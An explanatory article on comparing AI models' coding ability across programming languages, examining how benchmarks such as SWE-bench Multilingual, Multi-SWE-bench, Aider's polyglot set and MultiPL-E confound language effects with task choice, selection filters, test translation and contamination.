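# Comparing AI coding ability across programming languages by posing the same problem in each

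## What a same-problem comparison is meant to measure

AI models write code in many programming languages, but better in some than in others. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks whose answers are marked automatically. A same-problem comparison is a benchmark that sets each task in two or more languages, so a model might have to write the same text parser in Python, Go and Rust. Most benchmarks use different tasks for each language, so when a model scores lower in Go than in Python, researchers can't tell whether the language or the tasks caused the difference.

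Kabir Khandpur built SWE-bench Multilingual with the team behind SWE-bench, the standard Python benchmark for repairing real software. It has 300 tasks in nine languages, none of them Python. Each task consists of a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) and a copy of the project's code from before the fix. In 2025 Khandpur tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on the tasks using SWE-agent, software that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The model resolved 43% of the tasks with SWE-agent, compared with 63% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks that human annotators had checked.

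A problem counts as resolved when the model's code passes the unit tests, which are short pieces of code that run part of a program and check the result. *UTBoost* (2025) explains that SWE-bench uses two kinds: tests that fail until someone fixes the issue, and tests that already passed and must still pass. The harness is the software that gives the model the task, runs its code and determines whether it passed. SWE-bench's harness includes hand-written rules, about 23 lines for each repository, that extract the passes and failures from the test log. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, often averaged over repeated runs. The "% Resolved" column on the SWE-bench leaderboard is a similar measure.

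The Python and Go sets have no task or repository in common. The Go tasks come from Caddy (a web server), Terraform (a tool for configuring servers) and three other projects, and no Python version of them exists. A gap of twenty points between the sets therefore does not by itself show that the model is better at Python, though Khandpur cautiously concludes that it is. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper on a newer model, also credits the benchmark with "exposing language-specific differences in software-engineering performance".

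Khandpur noted that some languages may simply have had harder tasks. Without human ratings of difficulty, the post uses the number of lines that the accepted fix changed. That doesn't settle much, because Claude resolved the largest share of tasks in Rust (58%, against 31% for Go and 29% for C and C++ together) even though Rust fixes were longer on average. The choice of repositories matters at least as much. Claude resolved 2 of the 14 Caddy tasks and 11 of the other 28 Go tasks, so without Caddy the rate for Go would have been 39%, above JavaScript and TypeScript instead of below them.

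Scores on both sets have since risen considerably. By the spring of 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had passed 90% on Verified and reached 87.3% on Multilingual. The gap has narrowed, but the two scores still come from different sets of tasks. Developers are also moving away from Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) says the company dropped the set because of flawed tests and contamination (benchmark problems or their solutions turning up in a model's training data). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, has a section heading for Multilingual but not for Verified, and the main results table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), from late November, includes neither.

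### Why difficulty ratings do not rescue the comparison

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a larger benchmark from ByteDance with 1,632 issues in seven languages, includes human difficulty ratings. Annotators estimated how long a person would take to fix each issue. Issues estimated at up to 15 minutes count as easy, those at 15 minutes to an hour as medium, and longer ones as hard. For Python, the paper uses the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table gives results in four of the languages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with MopenHands, the ByteDance team's adaptation of the OpenHands agent.

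| Language | Tasks | Share rated hard | Resolved, all tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 500 | 9% | 52.2% | 71.6% | 44.8% | 11.1% |
| JavaScript | 356 | 68% | 5.1% | 30.0% | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Go | 428 | 31% | 7.5% | 11.3% | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| Rust | 239 | 20% | 15.9% | 21.2% | 13.5% | 14.9% |

Ratings like these allow a rough correction for difficulty. If the Python tasks had the same mix of easy, medium and hard as the JavaScript tasks, and Claude kept its Python success rate at each difficulty level, its Python score would fall from 52.2% to about 23%. The difference in mix therefore accounts for about 29 of the 47 points between the two languages. Using Go's mix instead lowers the Python score only to 43%, which leaves a 36-point gap between Python and Go.

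Those 36 points should not be attributed to Go itself. Of the 428 Go tasks, 397 come from the repository for GitHub's command-line tool, so the Go score is almost entirely a score on one project. The ratings are also hard to compare across languages, because each language had its own annotators and the Python ratings came from an earlier project, so tasks rated at fifteen minutes in two languages may not take the same time.

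The ByteDance team offers three explanations for the Python gap: harder tasks, agents that their developers had tuned for Python, and the complexity of the other languages. Only the last concerns the languages themselves, and the experiment cannot show how much of the gap comes from that complexity. The conference poster by Zan and colleagues is worded less carefully, claiming that "even the best models collapse beyond Python."

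SWE-bench Multilingual and Multi-SWE-bench rank Rust differently. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent did better in Rust than in any other language. On Multi-SWE-bench, the same model with an adapted version of the same agent resolved 6.7% of the Rust tasks, which puts Rust fifth of the seven new languages. Neither result can be treated as a fact about Rust without explaining the other.

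The objection applies to most multi-language benchmarks of this kind. Amazon Science's *SWE-PolyBench* (2025) has 2,110 tasks from 21 repositories in Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Python. Its best entry in April 2025, Amazon's own coding agent, resolved 31% of the Python tasks and 21% of the JavaScript ones, but the tasks again differ between languages. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) lists further benchmarks that each cover a single language. The more recent *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) spreads 100 tasks over 87 projects and 11 languages, or about nine tasks per language. These benchmarks still suit their main use, ranking models, because every model faces the same tasks, but they don't pose the same tasks in each language, which ranking languages would require.

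### Holding the problem fixed

The missing piece is easy to write down. Let s(T, L) be a model's score on a set of tasks T when it has to solve them in language L. The benchmarks above supply s(Go tasks, Go) and s(Python tasks, Python), and the difference between those two splits like this:

s(Go tasks, Go) − s(Python tasks, Python) = [s(Go tasks, Go) − s(Go tasks, Python)] + [s(Go tasks, Python) − s(Python tasks, Python)]

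The left-hand bracket is the effect of changing only the language, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of changing only the tasks. Both contain s(Go tasks, Python), the score the model would get on the Go tasks if it could do them in Python, which nobody has measured. Correcting for difficulty ratings is a way of guessing that score.

The language effect is the change in a model's result when only the required programming language changes. A parallel-task design measures it directly by posing the same problem in two or more languages. The design is fully crossed if every problem appears in every language under comparison. Language competence is the part of the language effect that comes from the model's proficiency in the language. Most of the difficulty in this field is in separating that part from the rest of the effect.

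Researchers first used this design on human programmers. In *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages*, Prechelt (2000) compared 80 programs that solved the same problem, turning telephone numbers into words, in C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl. Programs in the four scripting languages (Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl) took a median of 3.1 hours to write, compared with 10.0 hours for the other three languages. However, programmers using the same language differed, on average, at least as much as the languages did. Working conditions also differed. According to the fuller technical report, *An empirical comparison of C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx, and Tcl* (2000), the C, C++ and Java programmers were students who had to pass an acceptance test, while the others were volunteers from internet newsgroups who reported their own hours and had the correct outputs to test against.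 Prechelt trusted only the large differences between languages, and only for this problem.

*A Comparative Study of Programming Languages in Rosetta Code* (Nanz and Furia, 2014) covers 7,087 solutions to 745 tasks in eight languages. The solutions come from Rosetta Code, a wiki where volunteers solve the same tasks in whatever languages they like. To compare program length in two languages, Nanz and Furia kept only well-defined tasks with a working solution in both, and matched the solutions task by task. Java programs were 2.2 to 2.9 times as long as programs in the functional and scripting languages. Nanz and Furia did not match solutions by task when comparing crashes, arguing that failures in different solutions to a task are unrelated. Their finding that Go programs fail least (98% ran without error, compared with 85% for Python) therefore comes partly from programs that solve different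 tasks.

### How a change of language reaches the score

Using a language model avoids the worst problem in Prechelt's comparison, because one model can write in all seven languages and start each attempt with no memory of the previous one. Changing the language can still affect the score in at least six ways.

1. The wording of the prompt. A Python prompt can leave the type of an argument open. A Go or Rust prompt usually has to state it, which may help the model or may tie its hands.

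2. The tests. Somebody has to rewrite a Python unit test before it can check a Java program, and the new version may reject a right answer, for instance by insisting on an order that the original ignored. It may also let a wrong one through.

3. The toolchain and the time limits. The toolchain is the set of compilers, package managers and test runners that a language needs, and the harness has to cope with all of it. The ByteDance team found that OpenHands was turning tabs into spaces when it printed a model's changes, which made the patches impossible to apply. Go code is full of tabs, so until they fixed the bug, a fault in the harness could pass for weakness in Go. The choice of agent can even reverse an order: Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in TypeScript than in Rust with the adapted SWE-agent (11.2% against 6.7%) and far worse with MopenHands (2.2% against 15.9%). As for time limits, Nanz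 and Furia found the typical Python program about 30 times slower than the typical C program on heavy computations. A limit that suits C can fail a correct Python program.

4. The amount of work the language demands. Longer programs offer more places to go wrong, and they use up more of whatever budget the agent has. On Multi-SWE-bench the agents often failed because they ran out of their 50 rounds of interaction. Habit comes into it too. Prechelt's scripting programmers mostly reached for the lookup tables built into their languages, while the C++ and Java programmers ignored the ones in their libraries and wrote their own search structures, at much greater length.

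5. Exposure to published solutions. Lots of Go code in the training data makes a model better at Go, and that is competence. A published Go answer to the very problem in the test is contamination. The two are hard to tell apart from a score, and public answers are not spread evenly: at the time of Nanz and Furia's study, Rosetta Code had Python solutions for 675 of its tasks and F# solutions for 341. The risk also varies between benchmarks. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a paper on agents that rewrite their own code, treats SWE-bench as probably present in training data and Aider's polyglot set, a more obscure collection of exercises in several languages, as less likely to be there.

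6. The model's competence in the language: its syntax, its libraries, its type rules, and the way experienced users write it.

Posing the same problem in each language removes the difference between the tasks, which is the right-hand bracket in the equation. It also reduces differences in scores caused by the prompt and the tests, since every version has the same requirement to express, though how much depends on the quality of the port (the version of the problem carried over into another language). It doesn't remove the effects of compilers, time limits, program length or answers already on the web. A model could be as good at Rust as it is at Python and still score lower in Rust because slow compilation used up the time allowed.

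A team choosing a language for its coding agent should care about the language's whole effect, including slow compilation, because all of it will affect the agent's work. Someone who wants to know how well a model has learned Rust needs to isolate the model's competence. That means removing the language's other effects on the score one at a time, through careful translation, tests that check only a program's inputs and outputs, or statistical models of the scores.

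## Choosing the problems and giving every language the same set

In a same-problem comparison, every language has to get the whole list of problems. Aider's polyglot benchmark is the best-known set that fails this condition while appearing to meet it. Paul Gauthier, who develops the open-source coding assistant Aider, released the benchmark in December 2024 to compare the models that people use with the assistant. Aider (2024) took all its problems from one teaching site, Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Many exercises appear in several of these languages, but the set falls far short of including every exercise in all six, and the rule for choosing exercises makes scores by language misleading.

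### Where the exercises come from

Exercism is a site where people learn programming by solving small exercises. Volunteers maintain a separate course, called a track, for each language. The tracks draw on a shared pool of exercises, *problem-specifications* (2014), which has had 465 contributors. The pool contains a plain-English description of each exercise and, for many of them, a file of test inputs paired with the correct outputs.

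No track has to adopt a given exercise, and maintainers decide test by test which shared cases to include. Some cases carry a label such as "big-integers", so that a track can leave out cases with numbers too large for its language's ordinary integer type. Exercism never changes the input or expected output of a case once it is in the pool. A correction is added as a new case that points to the old one, and Exercism advises maintainers to decide by hand whether to switch. The documentation gives an invented example in which one case expects twice one to be 3 and a second case corrects the answer to 2, so a track that kept the first case would fail every correct program.

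Each track's maintainers then turn the data into tests in the track's language. They often write a small program that reads the shared file and fills in a template, as Exercism's *Test Generators* explains. They also write the track's stubs, which are starter files that usually contain a function's name and an empty body. An Exercism discussion suggests that each track has been free to decide whether to supply stubs.

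These choices change what a model has to do. In the public copy of the Python exercises on Hugging Face, the stub for the saddle-points exercise gives a function name and an argument called "matrix" but no types. The Python instructions also require the program to raise a particular kind of error, with a message, if the matrix is irregular, and a program that leaves out the message fails the tests. Exercism's shared data only marks that an error should occur, and each track checks for it in whatever way suits the language. Aider did not keep saddle-points for Python, but tracks have the same freedom with the exercises it did keep.

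Exercism guards against unsolvable exercises. Each exercise comes with a reference solution, a program known to be correct. A script that Exercism recommends to maintainers replaces the stub with this solution, enables any skipped tests and runs the full test suite. If all the tests pass, the exercise is solvable in that language, though the tests in another language may still be stricter.

### How Aider chose and ran the exercises

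Aider's previous benchmark consisted of 133 exercises from the Python track, according to LLM Stats' *Aider*, and good models had begun to pass most of them. The new set was meant to be hard enough that the best models would score between 5% and 50%. According to LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Edit*, an exercise was kept if at most three of seven top coding models had solved it, which left 225 exercises.

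Aider's selection code applies this rule to each language separately. It identifies an exercise by both language and name, so the Python and Rust versions of "poker" (pick the best hand from a list) count as two exercises. Both are in the benchmark, but if four models had solved the Python version and three the Rust version, only the Rust version would have been included.

The model receives the instructions and the stub, and must keep the existing function names and use only standard libraries. The harness saves the model's edits and runs the track's unit tests, which it has not shown the model. If any test fails, the harness gives the model the error output and one more attempt. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes the main score as the share of exercises in which all tests pass after the second attempt, which is a more lenient measure than pass@1.

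The second attempt can raise the score a lot. In a sample record from July 2024 in Aider's documentation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 57.1% of exercises on the first attempt and 77.4% after the second. (The record predates the polyglot set, and the percentages fit the 133 Python exercises.) Those twenty points came from error messages, which differ between languages. A Rust compiler rejects mismatched types before any test runs and usually prints a long explanation, while Python stops at the first bad call and prints where it happened. A model might recover more often in one language simply because that language's error messages are more helpful.

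The rule about standard libraries also affects languages unevenly. Python's standard library includes decimal arithmetic and Rust's does not, so a "decimal" exercise takes much more work in Rust. Aider's set includes that exercise for Rust but not for Python.

On 6 February 2025, about six weeks after the release, Aider added a setting that makes its C++ test script run all of an exercise's tests. Exercism's C++ test files normally enable only the first test, so that learners can turn on the rest one at a time. The same day, Aider installed Boost, a large collection of C++ libraries, in the test environment. If neither the setting nor Boost was in place earlier, the first C++ results were too lenient on most exercises and too harsh on any that needed Boost. The seven models' runs in December may have had the same faults, which would also have affected which C++ exercises were chosen for the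 set.

### How much the languages share

Harbor's *aider-polyglot*, a version of the benchmark for testing agents, lists the tasks by name. It has 49 tasks in JavaScript, 34 in Python, 30 in Rust, and 112 across C++, Go and Java. Matching task names across JavaScript, Python and Rust gives these overlaps.

| | JavaScript | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 49 | 34 | 30 |
| Also in JavaScript | – | 26 | 17 |
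| Also in Python | 26 | – | 14 |
| Also in Rust | 17 | 14 | – |
| In neither of the other two | 19 | 7 | 12 |

The three languages have 69 different exercises between them, and only 13 are in all three. Having all 69 in each language would require 207 versions, and Aider has 113. Adding the other three languages cannot increase the number of shared exercises, so at most 13 can be in all six.

A few exercises make sense in only one language, such as "macros" in Rust and "promises" in JavaScript, which are named after language features. But most of the 12 Rust exercises that are in neither the JavaScript nor the Python set would work in other languages too. Harbor's list for Rust includes "word-count" and "gigasecond", which asks for the moment a billion seconds after a given date. A Python programmer could do either in a few lines. They are absent from the Python set either because the Python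 track did not offer them or because at least four of the seven models solved them in Python.

Java's exercises overlap heavily with Python's, at least towards the end of the alphabet. From "sgf-parsing" onwards, all nine of Python's exercises are also among Java's twelve. Java also has ten of JavaScript's fourteen exercises in that range and three of Rust's six.

In Harbor Hub's *aider/aider-polyglot*, the first six C++ exercises, from "all-your-base" to "clock", are missing from the JavaScript, Python and Rust sets. Other exercises appear in nearly every language. C++ has "grade-school" and "robot-name", both in the common core of 13, and Go has "scale-generator", another of the 13. Go also has "pov", which it shares with Python but not with JavaScript or Rust.

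So a model's averages over the 49 JavaScript exercises and the 30 Rust exercises come mostly from different problems, and a gap between them could reflect the problems as well as the languages. SWE-bench Multilingual has the same flaw to a greater degree.

### Why selecting on failures distorts the comparison

The rule for selecting exercises distorts the comparison more than the missing overlap does. If an exercise is included only when most of the seven models fail it in a particular language, each language ends up with its own hardest exercises. A language in which models are weak contributes many exercises, including some that are hard only because of the language, while a language in which they are strong contributes the few that are hard for other reasons. This removes much of the difference between languages that the comparison is meant to measure.

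Suppose 100 exercises are each available in Python and in Rust. For the seven models, 50 are easy in both languages, 30 are easy in Python but hard in Rust, and 20 are hard in both. A new model then attempts all 100 in each language, with these invented results.

| Type of exercise | Number | Solved in Python | Solved in Rust | Versions the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy in both | 50 | 50 | 50 | none |
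| Hard only in Rust | 30 | 30 | 19 | Rust |
| Hard in both | 20 | 8 | 6 | Python and Rust |
| All | 100 | 88 | 75 | |

The model solves 88% of the exercises in Python and 75% in Rust. The filter keeps 20 exercises in Python, and the model solves 8 of them (40%). It keeps 50 in Rust, and the model solves 25 (50%). Rust now appears to be the stronger language by ten points, although the model didn't do better in Rust on any group of exercises.

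The number of exercises that survive in each language partly reflects how hard the seven models found it, since more exercises survive where the models failed more often. In the example, 50 survive in Rust and 20 in Python. But the counts in Aider's set also depend on how many exercises each track had to begin with, so JavaScript's 49 against Rust's 30 is not evidence that the models found JavaScript harder. The share of each track that survived would be a more useful figure, though it would still describe only seven models from 2024.

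Comparing only the shared exercises correctly shows that the invented model is better at Python. Of the 20 that are hard in both languages, it solves 8 in Python and 6 in Rust. Aider's set allows the same comparison on the 26 exercises that JavaScript and Python share, or the 14 that Python and Rust share. A model can solve both versions of an exercise, neither, only the first or only the second. Only the last two outcomes help show which language it is better at, and a statistical test for paired results can help judge whether the difference between their counts is more than luck.

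This is the best use of the set for comparing languages, but it has two weaknesses. With 14 exercises, one extra success moves a score by seven points, so only a large gap would be detectable. Also, the shared group includes only exercises that most of the seven models failed in both languages. This excludes the 30 exercises on which Rust made the difference in the example, which account for 11 of the 13 points between the languages.

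### What the headline score is good for

Gauthier built the set to rank models, and most of these objections matter much less for that purpose, as they do for SWE-bench Multilingual. Aider's users want to know which model will make working edits to their files, and a single score for a mixed workload is a reasonable answer. The mix is somewhat arbitrary, since JavaScript counts for 22% of the score and Rust for 13%, which favors a model that is unusually good at JavaScript.

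Selecting exercises by failures skews the ranking in one respect, by putting the seven models used to select the exercises at a disadvantage. In an extreme case, each of them has a 50% chance of solving any exercise, independently of the others. The exercises that at most three of them solve have 2.4 solvers on average, so the seven models score about 34% on the set if their original runs count. An eighth model of the same ability would score 50%. The disadvantage is smaller for real models because they tend to fail on the same exercises, and it does not affect comparisons between newer models.

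The scores climbed quickly. In December 2024 the software developer Simon Willison recorded early results of 62% for OpenAI's o1, 48.4% for a preview of DeepSeek V3, which was in second place, and 4% for GPT-4o mini. The top score was above the intended range almost from the start. In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet took the lead with 64.9% in a run that cost $36.83, according to Willison's *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*. By August GPT-5 had reached 88%, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported alongside the model's score on SWE-bench Verified.

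The official leaderboard has not kept up with new models since. Steel.dev's copy, *Aider*, last updated on 8 June 2026, covers the same 225 exercises and still has GPT-5 in first place. Steel.dev warns that models released after Aider's last run may be missing. The exercises are still in use. AI Stats' *Aider Polyglot* lists a score of 80% for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro from February 2026, taken from ByteDance's own results. Meridian Labs' *Datasets* offers the exercises as a task for testing agents. Results from an agent with its own tools are not directly comparable with Aider's results, which allow a model two attempts at each exercise.

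A model that scores 88% fails 27 of the 225 exercises, an average of four or five in each of the six languages. That is too few to tell whether the model is weak in a language or just failed a couple of awkward exercises. A score this high also leaves little room for ranking newer models.

Some of those failures may come from formatting errors rather than an inability to solve the problem. In the "diff" format that most of the leading entries use, the model has to quote the lines it is replacing and then give the new ones. If the quotation doesn't match the file, Aider can't apply the edit. Steel.dev's table shows that GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, produced well-formed edits in 91.6% of the 225 exercises, so it made formatting errors in the other 19. It is unclear how many of those 19 are among the 27 failures, because a model can recover from a bad edit.

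Perfect formatting does not guarantee a better score. OpenAI's o3 scored 81.3% alone, with 94.7% of edits well formed. When o3 planned the changes and GPT-4.1 wrote the edits, every edit was well formed, but the score was 78.2%. Format errors complicate a comparison of languages because they may be more common in some than in others. A long C++ file gives a model more text to misquote than a short Python one. The sample record in Aider's documentation counts malformed responses, syntax errors and timeouts only for the whole run, not for each language.

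The answers are also public. The six tracks are open GitHub repositories that contain both the tests and reference solutions, and many learners publish their own solutions on Exercism. Hugging Face hosts another collection of these exercises from Roo Code, another coding assistant, including "alphametics" and "beer-song", which are both in Aider's set. The exercises are much older than Aider's own repository and have been copied widely, even if that repository is as obscure as *Darwin Godel Machine* assumed.

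The filter gave some protection at first, because it would have removed any exercise that most of the seven models had memorised. But the answers have had more time to enter the training data of later models, and Aider's repository had not changed between its first day and June 2025. Memorisation could therefore explain part of the rise from 62% to 88%. The usual remedy is to test a model only on problems published after its training data ends, which a fixed set of old exercises doesn't allow. Published solutions are also unevenly spread across languages, so contamination could favour Python over Rust even on the 14 exercises they share.

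### Keeping the set crossed

Gauthier had a problem to solve, since exercises that every model passes can't reveal differences between models or languages. A benchmark can be hard and still fully crossed if its makers keep or drop each problem in all languages at once, for instance based on its combined results across them.

The choice of rule still affects the size of the gap. In the invented example, 50 exercises are hard in at least one language. When all 50 are posed in both languages, the model solves 38 in Python and 25 in Rust, a gap of 26 percentage points. The gap was 13 points on the original 100 exercises and 10 points on the 20 that are hard in both languages. All three comparisons use the same exercises in both languages and put Python ahead, but there is no single correct figure for its lead because the size of a language effect depends on the problem set. A benchmark that picks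 problems because languages differ on them will exaggerate the effect.

The alternative is to choose the problems without looking at any model's results. Thomas's *AoC 2025 LLM benchmark recap* did this on a small scale with Advent of Code, an annual December series of programming puzzles. Ten models attempted the same ten puzzle parts in twelve languages, from Python and Java to less common ones such as Elm and ReScript. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all 120 puzzle-language combinations on the first try. Qwen3-coder-next had a perfect run in only three languages, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in seven.

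The experiment found no language effect for the two models with perfect scores, which may only mean that the puzzles were too easy for them. The design is fully crossed, but the weaker models' results have gaps because, after certain failures, Thomas removed a model from the language and it forfeited the remaining parts. A model that failed early in Elm, for example, was not tested on the later puzzles in that language. Letting every model attempt every part would have filled those gaps, but the run would have taken longer and cost more.

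## Translating prompts and unit tests automatically

Thomas's comparison was fully crossed, but it had only ten puzzle parts. Writing hundreds of problems by hand in a dozen languages takes a lot of work, so several groups have written software to translate an existing Python benchmark into other languages. In *MultiPL-E*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023) did this for 18 languages with a system of the same name, first released in August 2022.

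They started from two collections of short Python functions. HumanEval, which OpenAI released with its early coding model Codex, has 164 problems. Each gives a function's name and arguments and describes in English what the function should do, usually with a few examples, and the model has to write the body. *MATCH* (2025), a paper on evaluating generated code, counts an average of 7.7 tests per problem and notes that people wrote the reference solutions. MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Python Programming, has around 1,000 crowdsourced exercises for beginners. According to *AlchemistCoder* (2024), a paper on training code models, each exercise has a description, a solution and three tests.

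MultiPL-E uses about 400 of the MBPP problems and changes their format. The original MBPP prompts include the assertions that will later test the model's program. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error unless a condition holds. Cassano and colleagues remove the assertions from the prompt. The prompt would then lack the function's name, so they add a signature, the line that states the name and arguments.

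### What the compilers have to translate

MultiPL-E has a separate compiler for each target language. A compiler is a program that converts code from one language into another, and these convert only the parts of a problem that surround the function body:

- the signature
- the types of the arguments and the result, if the target language requires them
- the description, with its examples and any words peculiar to Python
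- the assertions

Given the translated signature and description, the model writes the function body. MultiPL-E then adds the translated assertions, compiles the program if necessary, runs it in a sandbox with a time limit, and records either a pass or the kind of error.

Automatic translation is manageable because the compiler doesn't have to translate the function body. A Python function can contain any mixture of loops, classes and library calls, many of which have no exact counterpart in another language, and a compiler that handled all of them would be a major project. A HumanEval test only calls the function on a fixed value and compares the result with another fixed value. These values are numbers, strings, true-or-false values, lists, tuples (fixed groups such as pairs) and dictionaries, sometimes nested. The compiler needs one rule for each kind of value, and it can translate a list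 of dictionaries by applying the list rule and then the dictionary rule to each element. The scheme would fail for tests that pass functions as arguments, and MultiPL-E does not support such tests.

The compilers are therefore short, from 38 lines for Racket to 479 for Swift. All 18 together come to fewer than 2,400 lines, and the resulting benchmark has over 10,000 prompts.

MultiPL-E does not translate the reference solutions, so it has no known-correct Rust or Java program to show that the translated tests can be passed. Cassano and colleagues instead chose 23 problems with varied types and awkward values and checked them by hand in every language. Some errors got through. According to the MultiPL-E changelog, version 0.3.0 fixed bugs in prompts and tests that had lowered scores in some languages, and Java's score on HumanEval rose by about 2% as a result.

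### One problem in JavaScript and Rust

In problem 136 of HumanEval, a function receives a list of integers and returns the largest negative integer and the smallest positive one as a pair. If either is missing, Python's empty value, None, takes its place. JavaScript is dynamically typed, so it checks the types of values only while a program runs. Rust is statically typed, so its compiler checks types beforehand and the function's signature has to declare them. MultiPL-E's compilers apply their translation rules to the problem and produce these versions.

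| | Python | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | `[2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]` | `[2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]` | `vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]` |
| Expected answer | `(None, 1)` | `[void 0, 1]` | `(None, Some(1))` |
| Expected answer for a list holding only 0 | `(None, None)` | `[void 0, void 0]` | `(None, None)` |
| Comparison | `==` | `assert.deepEqual` | `assert_eq!` |

JavaScript has no standard tuple type, so Python lists and tuples both become arrays. `None` becomes `void 0`, which evaluates to `undefined`. Python's `==` compares two lists element by element, but JavaScript's equality operators check whether two arrays are the same object in memory, so they would reject a correct answer. The compiler therefore uses `assert.deepEqual`, a library function that compares the arrays' contents.

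Rust has a tuple type, and its equality operator already compares contents, but optional values are harder to translate. In Rust, an integer that may be missing has a different type from an ordinary integer, and its value is either `None` or a number wrapped in `Some`. The 1 in the expected answer must become `Some(1)`, while the 1 in the input list stays as it is. Both are written as 1 in the Python test, so the compiler needs the types in the signature to tell them apart. Most HumanEval problems already include those types, and Cassano and colleagues added them to the rest. MBPP has none, so MultiPL-E infers them from the values in the assertions.

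The Python terms in the problem descriptions need translating too. The description of problem 136 mentions a tuple and None, and a Python "list" is closer to a Rust vector. For Perl, MultiPL-E changes "dictionary" to "hash". It also changes "True" to 1 and "False" to an empty string, because Perl traditionally has no true-or-false type. It leaves "integer" alone because the descriptions often use the word in its mathematical sense.

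Translation can change even a simple value. In R, the compiler writes a pair of missing values as `c(NULL, NULL)`, but R discards NULLs when it builds a vector, so the test expects a single NULL. A program that returned two separate missing values would fail.

### Problems that drop out

MultiPL-E drops three HumanEval problems from every language, leaving 161, because their prompts contain Python helper functions that it can't translate. In two other problems, it replaces tests that used random inputs with fixed ones. For some statically typed languages, it also drops up to five problems whose types it can't translate, such as Any, which accepts every kind of value and has no natural equivalent in C++ or Rust.

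A missing problem affects the comparison only if some languages have it and others don't, because the languages are then scored on different sets. Suppose a model solves 45.9% of the 161 problems, and a language lacks five of them. If the model would have solved all five, its score on the other 156 is 44.2%, and if it would have solved none, the score is 47.4%. An error of a point or two hardly matters when two languages are twenty points apart, but it can reverse their order when they are close. As with Aider's set, the remedy is to compare languages only on the problems they share.

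The same limits rule out whole languages. C has no standard list or dictionary type, so a C prompt would have to use one of several outside libraries, and the score would depend heavily on which one. SQL works with tables and relations, so a problem that asks for a function has no natural SQL version.

### What the first experiments found

Cassano and colleagues tested three models in 19 languages, including Python. The largest was Codex (code-davinci-002), followed by CodeGen, with 16.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and InCoder, with 6.7 billion. To estimate pass@1, they generated 200 programs per prompt and averaged the share that passed every test. This was more than they needed, since the estimates seemed to settle after about 20 programs. They estimated that all the Codex runs would have cost about $37,000 if they had had to pay, and the other two models took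 about two years of GPU time.

Codex solved 45.9% of the HumanEval problems in Python. It scored 2.3 points higher in JavaScript, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and its scores in C++, Scala and TypeScript were about the same as in Python. It scored above 40% in Java, PHP, Ruby, Rust and Lua, but much lower in R (23%), D (22%) and Racket (18%). CodeGen did best in the languages used in its last training stage and in TypeScript, which closely resembles JavaScript. InCoder did best in Python by a clear margin. MBPP was easier for the models in nearly every language, and Codex scored 60.3% on its Python version.

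Cassano and colleagues also suggested, based on Codex's results outside Python, that leaked HumanEval solutions had a negligible effect on its scores. That argument is weak because, by their own statistics, Codex matched its Python score in only four other languages, and a model that has memorised a Python solution can draw on it when writing JavaScript. Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2022) showed in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* how much such a solution can help by putting it in the prompt. Their model trained only on Java solved 20% of the Java problems without the Python solutions and 36% with them, although it could write almost no Python.

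#### Popularity

All three models did best in the most common languages. Cassano and colleagues sorted the languages into four groups by their share of activity on GitHub and their rank in the TIOBE index of language popularity. On MBPP, Codex scored reliably lower in each of the three less common groups than in the most common one.

A language's popularity is only loosely linked to Codex's performance in it. Codex scored above 40% in Lua, which had 0.2% of GitHub activity, while Go had 7.9% and is not on the list of languages above 40%. Popularity is also only a proxy for the amount of code in a model's training data, which OpenAI has not published for Codex. A small, regular language may need fewer examples.

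#### Static types

Cassano and colleagues found no overall difference in Codex's performance between languages with and without static types, on either benchmark. On its own, this is weak evidence about whether declared types help or hinder a model, because languages such as Rust and Lua differ in far more than their type systems and each group had only nine or ten languages.

Their experiments within a single language are more convincing. When they replaced every type in the TypeScript signatures with Any, Codex's score fell by 2.5 points. When they ran its TypeScript programs without checking the types, the score did not change significantly, so most of the programs the type checker rejected were wrong anyway. Removing the types from the Python prompts made no significant difference either. Precise types seem to help where programmers normally write them, perhaps because the prompt then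 looks more like the code in the training data.

#### The wording of the prompt

Small choices in the translation changed scores as much as switching between some languages did. Perl passes all of a function's arguments in a single array, so MultiPL-E adds lines to the prompt that name each argument. Without those lines, Codex's Perl score fell by 8 points. Using multi-line instead of single-line comments raised its Racket score by 1.9 points and lowered its PHP score by 3.1 points, which is more than the gap between its Python and JavaScript scores.

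Cassano and colleagues also ran Codex on four forms of the HumanEval prompts. Removing the examples from the description had the clearest effect. Replacing Python terms made a small difference, and translating the examples into the target language had no reliable effect. The translations mattered most in seven languages, including Rust, Swift and Bash. A benchmark that left the descriptions in Python's vocabulary would slightly understate models' ability in those languages.

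Some failures come from confusion about which language to write. MultiPL-E's prompts don't name the target language, so the model has to infer it from the signature, the vocabulary and the examples. Racket files begin with the line `#lang racket`, which looks like a heading in the plain-text document format Markdown, and Codex often started writing Markdown instead. Naming the language didn't reliably help. It raised the Racket score from 18% to 20% but lowered the D score from 22% to 17%.

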